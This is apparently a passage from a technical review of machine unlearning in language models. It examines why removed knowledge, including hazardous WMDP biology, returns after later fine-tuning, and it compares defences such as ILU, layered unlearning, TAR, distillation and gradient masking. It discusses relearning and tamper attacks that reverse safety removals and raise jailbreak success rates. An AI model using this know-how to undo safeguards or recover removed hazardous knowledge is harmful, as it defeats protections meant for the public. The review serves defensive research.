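| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |

The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps, but in most cases 100 were enough to bring the knowledge back. General web text contains some biology, so a little of the recovery could be new learning, but 100 steps seem far too few to teach a whole subject from scratch.

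### Updates on related subjects

One explanation is that training on a subject brings back removed knowledge about that subject. Hu, Fu and colleagues tested a simple version of this with lists of first names. They trained a model to memorise lists containing "Anthony Mark", made it forget them, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps of fine-tuning, the model produced the pair in every test if it had originally appeared seven times, in 23 per cent of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. If this explanation is right, the risky updates are those that mention people or concepts closely tied to the removed material.

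Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark (unrelated to the bi-level method of the same name) partly to measure this. They argue that the forget and retain sets in older benchmarks have too little in common, which makes unlearning look cleaner than it would be in use. BLUR supplies update texts at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter, these are passages about the character, text about wizards and magic in general, and Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler. For RWKU, a test of facts about 200 famous people, they are text about films and celebrities, text about car brands, and Lorem Ipsum.

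The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the original model's answer reappears. SCRUB alternates between steps that push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's predictions and steps that keep its predictions on other data close to the original's.

| Test and method | After unlearning | Closely related | Loosely related | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
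| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
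| Famous people, SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

The results from Hu, Kale and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that every update text restored some removed knowledge and that more relevant text restored more. Filler text lowered the score on famous people for all three methods, and barely changed the score on Harry Potter for two of them. Text about car brands restored almost as much knowledge about celebrities as text about celebrities did, and with NPO it restored slightly more.

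BLUR also puts a question about forgotten material and an ordinary question in the same prompt. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, adding a Harry Potter question reduced the overlap with the original answer to the ordinary question from 0.311 to 0.142. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with unlearning, because any model has less room for each answer when it has to give two, and the comparison doesn't include the original model's score on the paired questions.

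Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) think the ranking by relevance is partly an artefact of text length, as they explain in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. BLUR trains for one pass through each text, so longer texts produce more updates. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for each text and recorded the best score at any step. The advantage of closely related text then mostly disappeared, and on Harry Potter even training on the filler restored about as much knowledge as training on the other two texts.

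This contradicts the table above, where filler did almost nothing after gradient ascent or NPO. Using an equal number of steps is a clear improvement. Taking the best score is more debatable. It suits a study of the worst case, but the highest of 30 readings (the number used for Harry Potter) is inflated by random fluctuation and can hide real differences. A provider running a monthly update also doesn't stop at the step where the forgotten answers happen to be strongest, so the score at the end of the run is closer to what its users would see.

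### Updates with the same sentence form

Yoon and colleagues argue that shared wording matters more than a shared subject. They measure the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of the sentence. "Born in Rome" and "Born in Lima" differ in three of twelve characters, so their similarity is 0.75.

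Their main experiment separated the two kinds of similarity. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then trained one group of models on other questions about the same authors, and a second group on full-name questions about different authors. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.235 for the first set and 0.451 for the second.

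The second set, full-name questions about strangers, restored more names than the first with all three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set brought names back within a few updates. The first set, questions about the same authors, brought back none even after many updates, even though it contained the forgotten names. For example, one of its answers is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The test requires recalling the name from the place, the reverse of the order in that answer, which may be one reason the first set helped so little.

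To find out why, they split each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is ...") and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the average loss rose faster on the stock phrasing than on the name, so gradient ascent had mostly taught the model not to begin the sentence. Training on the same sentence about other people restored the beginning, and the model could then produce the name. The gradients in the unlearned model fit this explanation, because the gradient on the full-name questions was much closer in direction to the gradient on the forgotten questions than the gradient on the same-author questions was.

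One remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning. GPT-4o rewrote the questions in varied forms, which reduced their similarity to the full-name questions about other authors from 0.451 to 0.224. Gradient ascent then suppressed the names and the phrasing about equally. After 50 unlearning steps, the same update no longer brought any names back. Forgetting also took fewer steps, so it did less damage. The model's answers about the retained authors had an overlap of 0.405 with the correct ones, compared with 0.104 without paraphrasing.

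The remedy takes little extra effort, and a provider could apply it to almost any method that works from a forget set. But TOFU is a favourable test for the remedy because the benchmark's questions follow unusually rigid patterns. The update data also kept the original wording, and an update worded like the paraphrases would be a harder test.

Other evidence fits the explanation less well. In one of Hu, Fu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on WMDP was 24.7 per cent after unlearning, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on related general knowledge in English raised it to 47.8 per cent, and similar text in German raised it to 43.8 per cent, though German sentences share little surface form with English questions. Fine-tuning on gibberish left it at 25.1 per cent. In the experiment with names, however, Japanese text ending in "Anthony" and gibberish both had a 9 per cent success rate, while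 lists of English women's names reached 20 per cent. The subject and form of the text both seem to matter, to degrees that vary with the task.

The similarity scores for BLUR's texts do not settle the question either. On Harry Potter, they were 0.189 for closely related text, 0.177 for loosely related text and 0.182 for filler. Differences this small can hardly explain the large advantage that closely related text had in BLUR's own results.

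Under any of the explanations, the worst case for a provider is new training data that shares both the layout and the subjects of the deleted data. This case is common, since next month's customer records or staff biographies will probably come from the same source as the deleted ones. Under the sentence-form explanation, records about entirely different subjects could also bring the deleted knowledge back if they share the layout, and a filter that screens updates by subject would let them through.

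### What suppression leaves in the weights

A more general explanation is that unlearning often blocks an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Doshi and Stickland's results support this. After LLMU, Zephyr answered only 18.5 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, but much of the shortfall came from questions it failed to answer at all. When it did answer, it was right 68.9 per cent of the time, slightly above the original model's 66.5 per cent. This is the clearest case, since the other unlearned models scored below their originals on this measure in biology. The questions Zephyr still answered may also have been easier.

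If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, the unlearning method should matter more than the content of later training, and nearly any training that restores fluent answers could bring the knowledge back. Models that never learned the material should be safe from this. That fits the results in *Deep Ignorance*, where ordinary fine-tuning undid circuit breaking but did not restore biology knowledge in models pretrained on filtered text. But suppression alone doesn't explain why training on related text restored WMDP answers and training on gibberish did not.

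How much knowledge appears to return also depends on the test. Hu, Fu and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr, which cut its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 51.8 to 30.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on related text raised it to 48.1 per cent. But when the model had to write out its answers, fine-tuning raised its quality score only from 1.89 to 2.24 out of 10, compared with 5.92 before unlearning, and most of the answers were a single token repeated.

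Like this team, Yoon and colleagues found that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights to save computation, increases the risk that removed knowledge returns. Removals made with LoRA were easier to reverse, and later fine-tuning with LoRA restored names faster than fine-tuning the full model.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, take suppression to its limit. The developer specifies only what to keep, such as medicine, and the model forgets everything else. The loss is

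$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The first term uses text the model generates to push its predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The second term trains the model as usual on the retain set. When a prompt leads to nearly uniform predictions, the system replaces the output with a fixed refusal.

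This works very well when measured straight after unlearning. One set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded 18.1 per cent of the time on the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.1 per cent afterwards, while average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 42.9 to 44.7 per cent. After ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples, the jailbreaks succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time.

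The method is vulnerable to later training because almost any new text outside medicine belongs to what the model is supposed to have forgotten. An update on news or cookery trains the model to make confident predictions again, which works against the first term. As its predictions become less uniform, the check that triggers the refusal should also fire less often. Sasaki and colleagues consider the method less suitable for general-purpose models because the developer has to define the abilities to keep. For the same reason, it is a poor fit for a model that will receive varied updates.

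Training on harmless data can also easily weaken a simpler kind of suppression, in which chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. For comparison, the original chat models were fine-tuned on medical instructions without any unlearning. The success rate of the same jailbreaks rose from 18.1 to 60.3 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and it rose in seven of eight cases across four models and two sets of jailbreaks.

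### Updates that retrace the erasure

Stored knowledge still needs something to bring it out. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the weights. The input is a list of true-or-false variables. Certain groups of these variables are called clauses, and the network has to detect whether all the variables in at least one clause are true. Each clause stands for one concept.

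The researchers erased a clause by gradient ascent, a task vector or distillation. The task-vector method worked like MSA, but fine-tuned a copy of the current network instead of an old checkpoint. Distillation trained a fresh network to imitate the original on the other clauses only. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on the other clauses and counted how often it could again detect at least 80 per cent of the erased clause's examples within 60 steps.

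| Method | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent and the task vector had hardly changed the weights, while the distilled network had developed an entirely different set. With separate variables, however, the distilled network also failed to relearn the clause within 60 steps when the training data included it along with the others, so its resistance to relearning may only mean that it was slow to change.

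Kodama and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning reversed the erasure or merely jolted the weights. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the difference between the original and erased weights, and $d_f$ the difference that later fine-tuning makes. They split $d_f$ into a part $d_f^{\parallel}$ along the line of $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated the parallel fraction,

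$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}.$$

If $d_0=(3,4)$, a change of $(0.6,0.8)$ has a parallel fraction of 1, and a change of $(0.8,-0.6)$ has a parallel fraction of 0. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses after task-vector erasure gave average parallel fractions between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, the averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Random changes would average about 0.3 to 0.4 with clauses of this size, so random drift is a poor explanation for these results.

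This is weaker evidence of reversal than it seems. The fraction ignores the sign, so a change of $(-0.6,-0.8)$, which would deepen the erasure, also scores 1. The return of the clause suggests that the weights usually moved back, but the fraction alone does not show this. The task's design may also inflate the fraction. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so any training is likely to change their weights by similar amounts. That alone could make erasure and recovery lie along the same line. The fraction was also high for clauses that nobody had erased. Language models lack this built-in symmetry, and it is an open question whether their updates retrace an erasure so closely.

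If this explanation is right, the riskiest updates are those that use the same features as the removed knowledge, which fits the higher recovery rates for clauses with shared variables. Retraining on old data may also be risky. The other clauses had been part of the network's original training, so learning them again moved its weights back towards their earlier values. Yoon and colleagues' questions about other authors also came from data the model had already learned. A provider that mixes old retained data into each update to prevent catastrophic forgetting might therefore help the removed material return. Entirely new text could be safer, but these experiments do not test that.

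### A rebound that needs no related text

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) give a mathematical account in which part of the pull back toward earlier behavior comes from the model's own state. They study the probability that a model gives a desired kind of answer, which for unlearning would be any answer that doesn't reveal the removed fact.

Call this probability $\pi^+$, and let $\pi^-=1-\pi^+$. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the model's distributions over the next token when the answer is of the desired or the undesired kind, and $p$ the distribution in the update data. In the simplest case, with a single token to predict, one training step changes $\pi^+$ in proportion to

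$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[\underbrace{-\pi^+\sum_i(q_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_i(q_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{\sum_i(q_i^+-q_i^-)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\Big].$$

The driving force depends on the update data and is close to zero when those data are unrelated to both safe and revealing answers, but the rebound remains. Suppose an unlearned model gives a safe answer 95 per cent of the time, always with the same token, and otherwise reveals the removed fact, also with a single token. The rebound is $-0.95+0.05=-0.90$, which pulls the model back towards revealing the fact. If the safe answers were spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound would be $-0.095+0.05=-0.045$, twenty times weaker.

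In a real model, these terms are weighted by a matrix called the kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one text shifts the predictions on another. It plays the same role as the product $g_N\cdot g_F$ in the simple account of interference, but token by token. This analysis predicts that even an unrelated update can risk bringing removed knowledge back, especially when unlearning has taught the model a single stock reply such as "I don't know". It therefore favours unlearning with varied replies, much as Yoon and colleagues' work favours varied questions in the forget set.

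Huang and colleagues tested the idea on safety training. They trained models to answer harmful requests safely, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when they started out equally safe. This matches the prediction, though the researchers did not measure the forces directly.

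They suggest their theory only as a possible explanation of benign relearning, and their main experiments cover safety, misaligned behaviour and the sentiment of film reviews, not unlearning. The theory applies to supervised fine-tuning on limited data while the kernel stays relatively stable, so it may not cover a long continued-pretraining run or reinforcement learning. The results with filler also fit poorly with a rebound that needs no related data, since filler slightly strengthened forgetting in BLUR's test on famous people. The kernel could explain this if training on meaningless Latin hardly affects how the model answers real questions, but nobody has measured this effect in that test.

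The theory also applies to re-teaching. Huang and colleagues trained models towards one kind of behaviour, trained them back until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first training. The models relearned the behaviour faster when the first stage had lasted longer. If removed facts work the same way, training on the obituary could restore Holt's home town in fewer steps than it would take to teach it to a model that had never known it.

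## Making a removal survive later training

A developer who expects more training after unlearning has several options. Changing the unlearning run itself takes the least computation. Training new weights on the unlearned model's outputs takes much more, and confining the knowledge to removable parts of the network usually has to start in pretraining. The developer can also accept that the removal will wear off and keep repeating the unlearning.

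### Adding a penalty for sensitivity to fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to an existing unlearning loss such as NPO's or RMU's. They call the method invariant LLM unlearning, or ILU. It borrows from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for training models that work equally well in several environments, and treats each later fine-tuning task as an environment. Let $S$ be a fine-tuning dataset and $\ell_w(\theta;S)$ the model's loss on it after multiplying all its output scores by $w$. The objective is

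$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial \ell_w(\theta;S)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when making the model slightly more or less confident would not change its loss on $S$. For one prediction with scores $z_i$, probabilities $p_i$ and correct answer $y$, the derivative is $\sum_i p_iz_i-z_y$. If the model scores two answers 2 and 0 and the first is correct, the derivative is about −0.24 and the penalty is 0.06. If the second is correct, the penalty is 3.1. But if both scores are 0, the penalty is 0 whichever answer is correct. A model can therefore have no penalty and still have plenty to learn from $S$, so the theoretical link between the penalty and protection from fine-tuning is rather weak.

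But the penalty worked well in the experiments. The researchers unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using GSM8K's maths problems as $S$. They then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K or on one of five other tasks: news classification, film-review sentiment, paraphrase detection, and two tests of language understanding. The table gives the percentage of WMDP's biosecurity questions that the model got wrong, where guessing would give 75. Each figure after fine-tuning is the average of measurements at three points in the run.

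| Method | Before fine-tuning | After GSM8K | After the other five tasks (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 36 | 37 | 37 |
| RMU | 68 | 41 | 42 |
| RMU with ILU | 68 | 64 | 65 |
| NPO | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| NPO with ILU | 56 | 57 | 57 |

The protection extended to tasks that the penalty had not used, and the models learned the new tasks about as well as before. ILU also helped with records. On MUSE's news articles, NPO reduced a score for word-for-word recall from 58.40 to 2.53, but fine-tuning on one of the language tests raised it to 57.27, close to its original level. With ILU, the score stayed at 0 after every fine-tuning task.

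Adding two more datasets to the penalty gave no further protection. Wang and colleagues suggest that each extra dataset adds a constraint on the unlearning, which makes the optimisation harder. Using the forget set as $S$ also worked less well, because the model can then lower the penalty by answering the forbidden questions correctly.

They explain why a single unrelated dataset is enough by comparing directions in weight space. After NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the change unlearning had made (the cosine between the two changes was −0.41), while after ILU the two changes were almost perpendicular (0.09). If different tasks tend to push the weights back in a similar direction, protecting against one of them should help against the others. Not all the measurements support this account. The direction of fine-tuning was also closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning after ILU (0.36) than after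 NPO (0.16), and the researchers treat such alignment as a sign that unlearning is being undone.

All six tasks are narrow. A month of continued pretraining on general text would probably change the weights more, and in more directions, so a developer would have to test ILU on that kind of update before relying on it.

### Unlearning in layers

ILU is designed for unrelated updates. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) presents Layered Unlearning, a method for cases where later data includes some of the removed material and training on it might make the model relearn the rest. The researchers suspect that ordinary unlearning builds a single shared inhibitor that suppresses the whole forget set, so relearning any part of the set would disable the inhibitor for all of it.

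Their remedy is to build several inhibitors. The developer splits the forget set at random into subsets, say $A$, $B$ and $C$, and unlearns in three stages, with $R$ as the usual retain set:

| Stage | Unlearn | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | $B$, $C$ and $R$ |
| 2 | $A$ and $B$ | $C$ and $R$ |
| 3 | $A$, $B$ and $C$ | $R$ |

The first stage has to suppress $A$ while preserving $B$ and $C$, so the model needs an inhibitor that affects only $A$. The second stage adds an inhibitor for $A$ and $B$, and the third adds one for all three. If later training teaches the model $B$ again, this should remove the last two inhibitors but leave the first, so $A$ stays suppressed. Relearning $A$ removes all three inhibitors and exposes $A$, $B$ and $C$. The most sensitive material should therefore be removed first.

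The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B with WMDP. They retrained the model on one subset, either as multiple-choice questions or as raw text on the subject, and measured its accuracy on the other two. Averaging their results by direction gives:

| Method | Relearn later subset, test earlier: questions | Same: raw text | Relearn earlier subset, test later: questions | Same: raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
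| RMU | 41% | 47% | 44% | 47% |
| Layered RMU | 30% | 41% | 47% | 52% |
| SimNPO | 51% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Layered SimNPO | 43% | 45% | 41% | 39% |

With RMU, layering protected the earlier subsets but weakened protection for the later ones. When the retraining used raw text, which is closer to what an update contains, the two effects nearly cancelled, with overall accuracy at 46.5 per cent with layers and 47.3 without. Layering worked better with SimNPO, where it lowered recovery in both directions and for both kinds of retraining, by about nine points on average.

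Layering takes longer than ordinary unlearning and needs careful tuning at every stage. The model has to tell each pair of subsets apart, which means 3 pairs for three subsets but 66 for twelve. Qian and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on unrelated data, so their results are weak evidence of whether a removal would survive an ordinary monthly update.

### Simulating later training

ILU uses one derivative as a stand-in for later training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulate the training itself in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model already put through ordinary unlearning and then runs two nested loops.

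In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps to restore the removed knowledge. The outer loop measures how well the copy has resisted, uses that measurement to adjust the original weights, and discards the copy. Each outer step averages over several simulated attacks $a$ and minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

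where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the attack. An exact gradient would have to pass back through every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, $a(\theta)=\theta+\Delta$. It computes the gradient at $\theta+\Delta$ and applies it at $\theta$.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}}$ was crucial. With an obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions on the removed subject eventually held the attacker back throughout the inner loop.

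The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not used in its training, and it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They assume an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps. A 10,000-step monthly update is far longer, though most of its text would be unrelated to the removed subject.

Later evaluations of TAR are less favourable, mainly because it needs so much computation. Wang and colleagues compared it with ILU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same six unrelated tasks. After fine-tuning, the TAR and ILU models both got 70 per cent of the WMDP questions wrong on average, against 61 per cent for plain NPO. TAR took 7,442 minutes to train, ILU 118 and NPO 15. The comparison did not include the deliberate attacks that TAR was built to resist. On those attacks, Qian and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation that one of them co-wrote, and conclude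 that no proposed defence, including TAR, has consistently withstood relearning.

A cheaper relative of TAR seeks flat minima, regions of weight space where small changes hardly affect the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, can apply this idea to the forgetting loss by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta).$$

In practice, SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that undoes forgetting fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. It works like TAR with a one-step attack. If the forgetting loss has second derivative $h$ at its minimum, a later update that moves the weights by 0.5 raises the loss by about $h/8$, which is 1.25 when $h=10$ and 0.0125 when $h=0.1$. This estimate holds only near the minimum, so a flat minimum does not guarantee that the forgetting will survive a long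 update that moves the weights further away.

The evidence on SAM fits that limit. SAM did best when Wang and colleagues retrained their unlearned Zephyr models on only 60 examples from the forget set. The share of WMDP questions answered wrongly fell from 68 to 36 per cent after RMU and from 68 to 54 with ILU, but only from 66 to 60 with SAM. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested longer relearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. By 500 steps, much of the removed ability had returned in models trained with SAM and in those trained with RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of unwanted text.

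Results from a single run can also be misleading. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise models had harmfulness scores of 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 after the same attack, with only the random seed changed. A rival method, BECON, scored between 24.57 and 27.47, so RepNoise did better than BECON with the first seed and worse with the other two.

### Distilling the unlearned model into new weights

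All these methods keep most of the old weights, and an experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues suggests those weights are the problem. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another only on English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on text in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. Judged by its outputs, it had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

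In practice, nobody has the English-only model to imitate. So the researchers apply an ordinary unlearning method, then use distillation to train a new, randomly initialised model on the unlearned model's predictions. The new model picks up the abilities that show in those predictions, but mostly not the ones that unlearning only suppressed. With all three unlearning methods they tried, it resisted relearning better than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

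Training a new model is expensive, so they also developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and then repairs them by distillation, starting from

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from scratch. The main comparisons used $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$. With those settings, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 0.5 give $0.4\times2+0.06\times0.5=0.83$, so the damage comes mostly from shrinking the weights.

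More damage increased resistance but took longer to repair. In the Korean test, the relation was roughly linear. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed for retraining and labels for only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The middle of the range is less attractive. A commenter in an online discussion of the work read the results as requiring about 30 per cent of the retraining computation for half the resistance. The researchers agreed that this was not a small amount of computation but replied that developers previously had no such trade-off available.

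Results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. For WMDP the team used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights, and a milder setting with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers attribute the weaker results to a short repair phase, in which they distilled on a text sample only 0.015 per cent as large as the original pretraining data.

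The same commenter objected that the method may amount to data filtering. If an unlearned model produces noise on harmful text and behaves normally otherwise, it works as a classifier. Distilling from it would then have much the same effect as filtering out the harmful text with a classifier and distilling the original model on the rest.

The researchers replied that a student learns from its teacher's predictions, which can reveal removed facts even on harmless text. Suppose a company has a secret data centre in one city, and a harmless sentence mentions its data centre in another. A teacher that knows about both will give some probability to the first city when it predicts the place name, so filtering the text would not stop the leak, whereas unlearning the teacher first might. They reported a preliminary experiment on children's stories in which filtering before distillation failed, though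 it worked better for separating languages. They also argued that unlearning needs few labels, but the commenter answered that the same few labels could train a classifier, which seems right. The researchers also said that a developer can check an unlearned teacher before distilling it, while the effects of filtering only appear after training.

The argument about the leak is the best of these, but it also applies to imperfect unlearning. The researchers mention a small model that unlearned how to tell stories involving trees, but whose student was still easy to retrain. In their arithmetic test, RMU did not suppress multiplication and division very well, and its student relearned them faster than the other students did. So distillation depends on good unlearning beforehand. It makes most sense for developers who already distil a large model into a smaller one for release, because they can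 apply unlearning to the large model first with little extra work.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

If the developer can plan ahead, it can train the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a known part of the network. Gradient routing does this by controlling which weights each example may update. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improve on it with Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the removable subject and apply different rules to different text:

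- Text labelled as the removable subject passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as something else passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains everything as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The original gradient routing method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disrupted learning in other layers and let some knowledge of the subject into the ordinary weights. SGTM instead blocks the weight updates directly.

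The main advantage of reserving weights over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject tends to update them too. In a bilingual model with 64 million weights, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leak into the remaining weights was smaller in larger models, but the largest model the researchers tested had 64 million weights.

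They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, and counted how many steps of fine-tuning on a half-biology mixture restored its biology knowledge to the level of an ordinary model. RMU lasted 50 steps, filtering out only biology lasted 325, and SGTM lasted 350. Strict filtering, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, lasted 350 as well. SGTM kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than strict filtering did, but needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

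Reserving weights for each subject does not work for millions of separate records. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes models called NULLs, in which records share neurons in different combinations. Each layer has 500 backbone neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. Every source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own set of 100 sinks, which a random-number generator picks using the source's identifier. Facts found in only one source tend to settle in its sinks, since updates from other text disturb those neurons less often. Facts found in many sources end up in the backbone. To unlearn an article, the provider stops activating its set of sinks, with no further training.

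The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million articles. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts unique to it and preserved facts it shared with others, much as retraining without the article did. In a separate model, they treated the Harry Potter books as one source. After removal, when they fine-tuned the model on part of the books, it learned the rest no faster than a model with no earlier training on them. The same fine-tuning reversed NPO within 10 steps. General abilities matched those of a standard model, with average scores of 0.560 and 0.555 on four tests.

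Switching off a set of sinks leaves the weights in place, which is a problem if the provider publishes them. The provider can zero those neurons instead, but other sources use them too. Each deletion zeroes 1 in 80 neurons in the pool, so after 12 random deletions the remaining articles would have lost about 14 per cent of their sinks on average, and after 55 they would have lost half. Permanent zeroing is therefore better suited to removing a few large sources than to handling a steady flow of individual requests.

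For a model that keeps training, the harder problem is preserving the removal through later updates. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to post-train a NULLs model without mixing the sources again, and how to handle removal requests that do not match a source defined in advance. An SGTM model has a similar weakness, because ordinary updates could write the removed subject into any of its weights. To prevent this, the developer would have to label and route every later update too.

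Two other designs reduce planning or duplication. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a single pretraining run produces several removable modules with the same computation as training an ordinary model, whereas filtering needs a separate model for each combination of permitted capabilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from an existing pretrained model, moves hazardous knowledge into added modules, deletes those modules before release and then uses light RMU to clean up what remains. The use of RMU suggests that some hazardous knowledge stays outside the modules, and later training might undo this clean-up as it undoes RMU elsewhere.

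### Renewing the removal

A provider that controls its own model does not need a permanent removal. It can filter the removed material out of the training data for each update, mix unlearning steps on the forget set into the update, or unlearn again before every release. Filtering stops the update from teaching the material again, but the material can still re-emerge when the model trains on other data, so filtering cannot replace the other two methods.

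The table shows the estimated computation for twelve monthly updates of 10,000 steps each, assuming that a classifier uses the same share of training compute as the one in *Deep Ignorance* and that a forget-set step takes as much computation as an ordinary one. The running times are those Wang and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a larger model or forget set would take longer.

| Schedule | Computation over the year | Forget set needed all year |
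|---|---|---|
| Filter every update | Under 1% of the year's training | No, but some description of it |
| One forget-set step per 100 learning steps | 1,200 steps, or 1% of the year's training | Yes |
| Plain NPO after every update | 184 minutes | Yes |
| ILU once | 118 minutes | No |
| ILU after every update | 24 hours | Yes |
| TAR once | 124 hours | No |

One run of ILU takes as much computation as nearly eight runs of plain NPO, so it saves computation only if the removal lasts through at least eight updates. One run of TAR takes as much as 486 runs of NPO, or about 40 years of monthly repeats, so saving computation is a poor reason for a provider that hosts its own model to choose TAR. But each repeat may also damage utility and requires a new round of testing. Mixing forget-set steps into the update avoids a separate unlearning run but interferes with learning all month. If the model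 is open-weight, nobody can repeat the removal in copies that other people have downloaded, so the first removal has to last.

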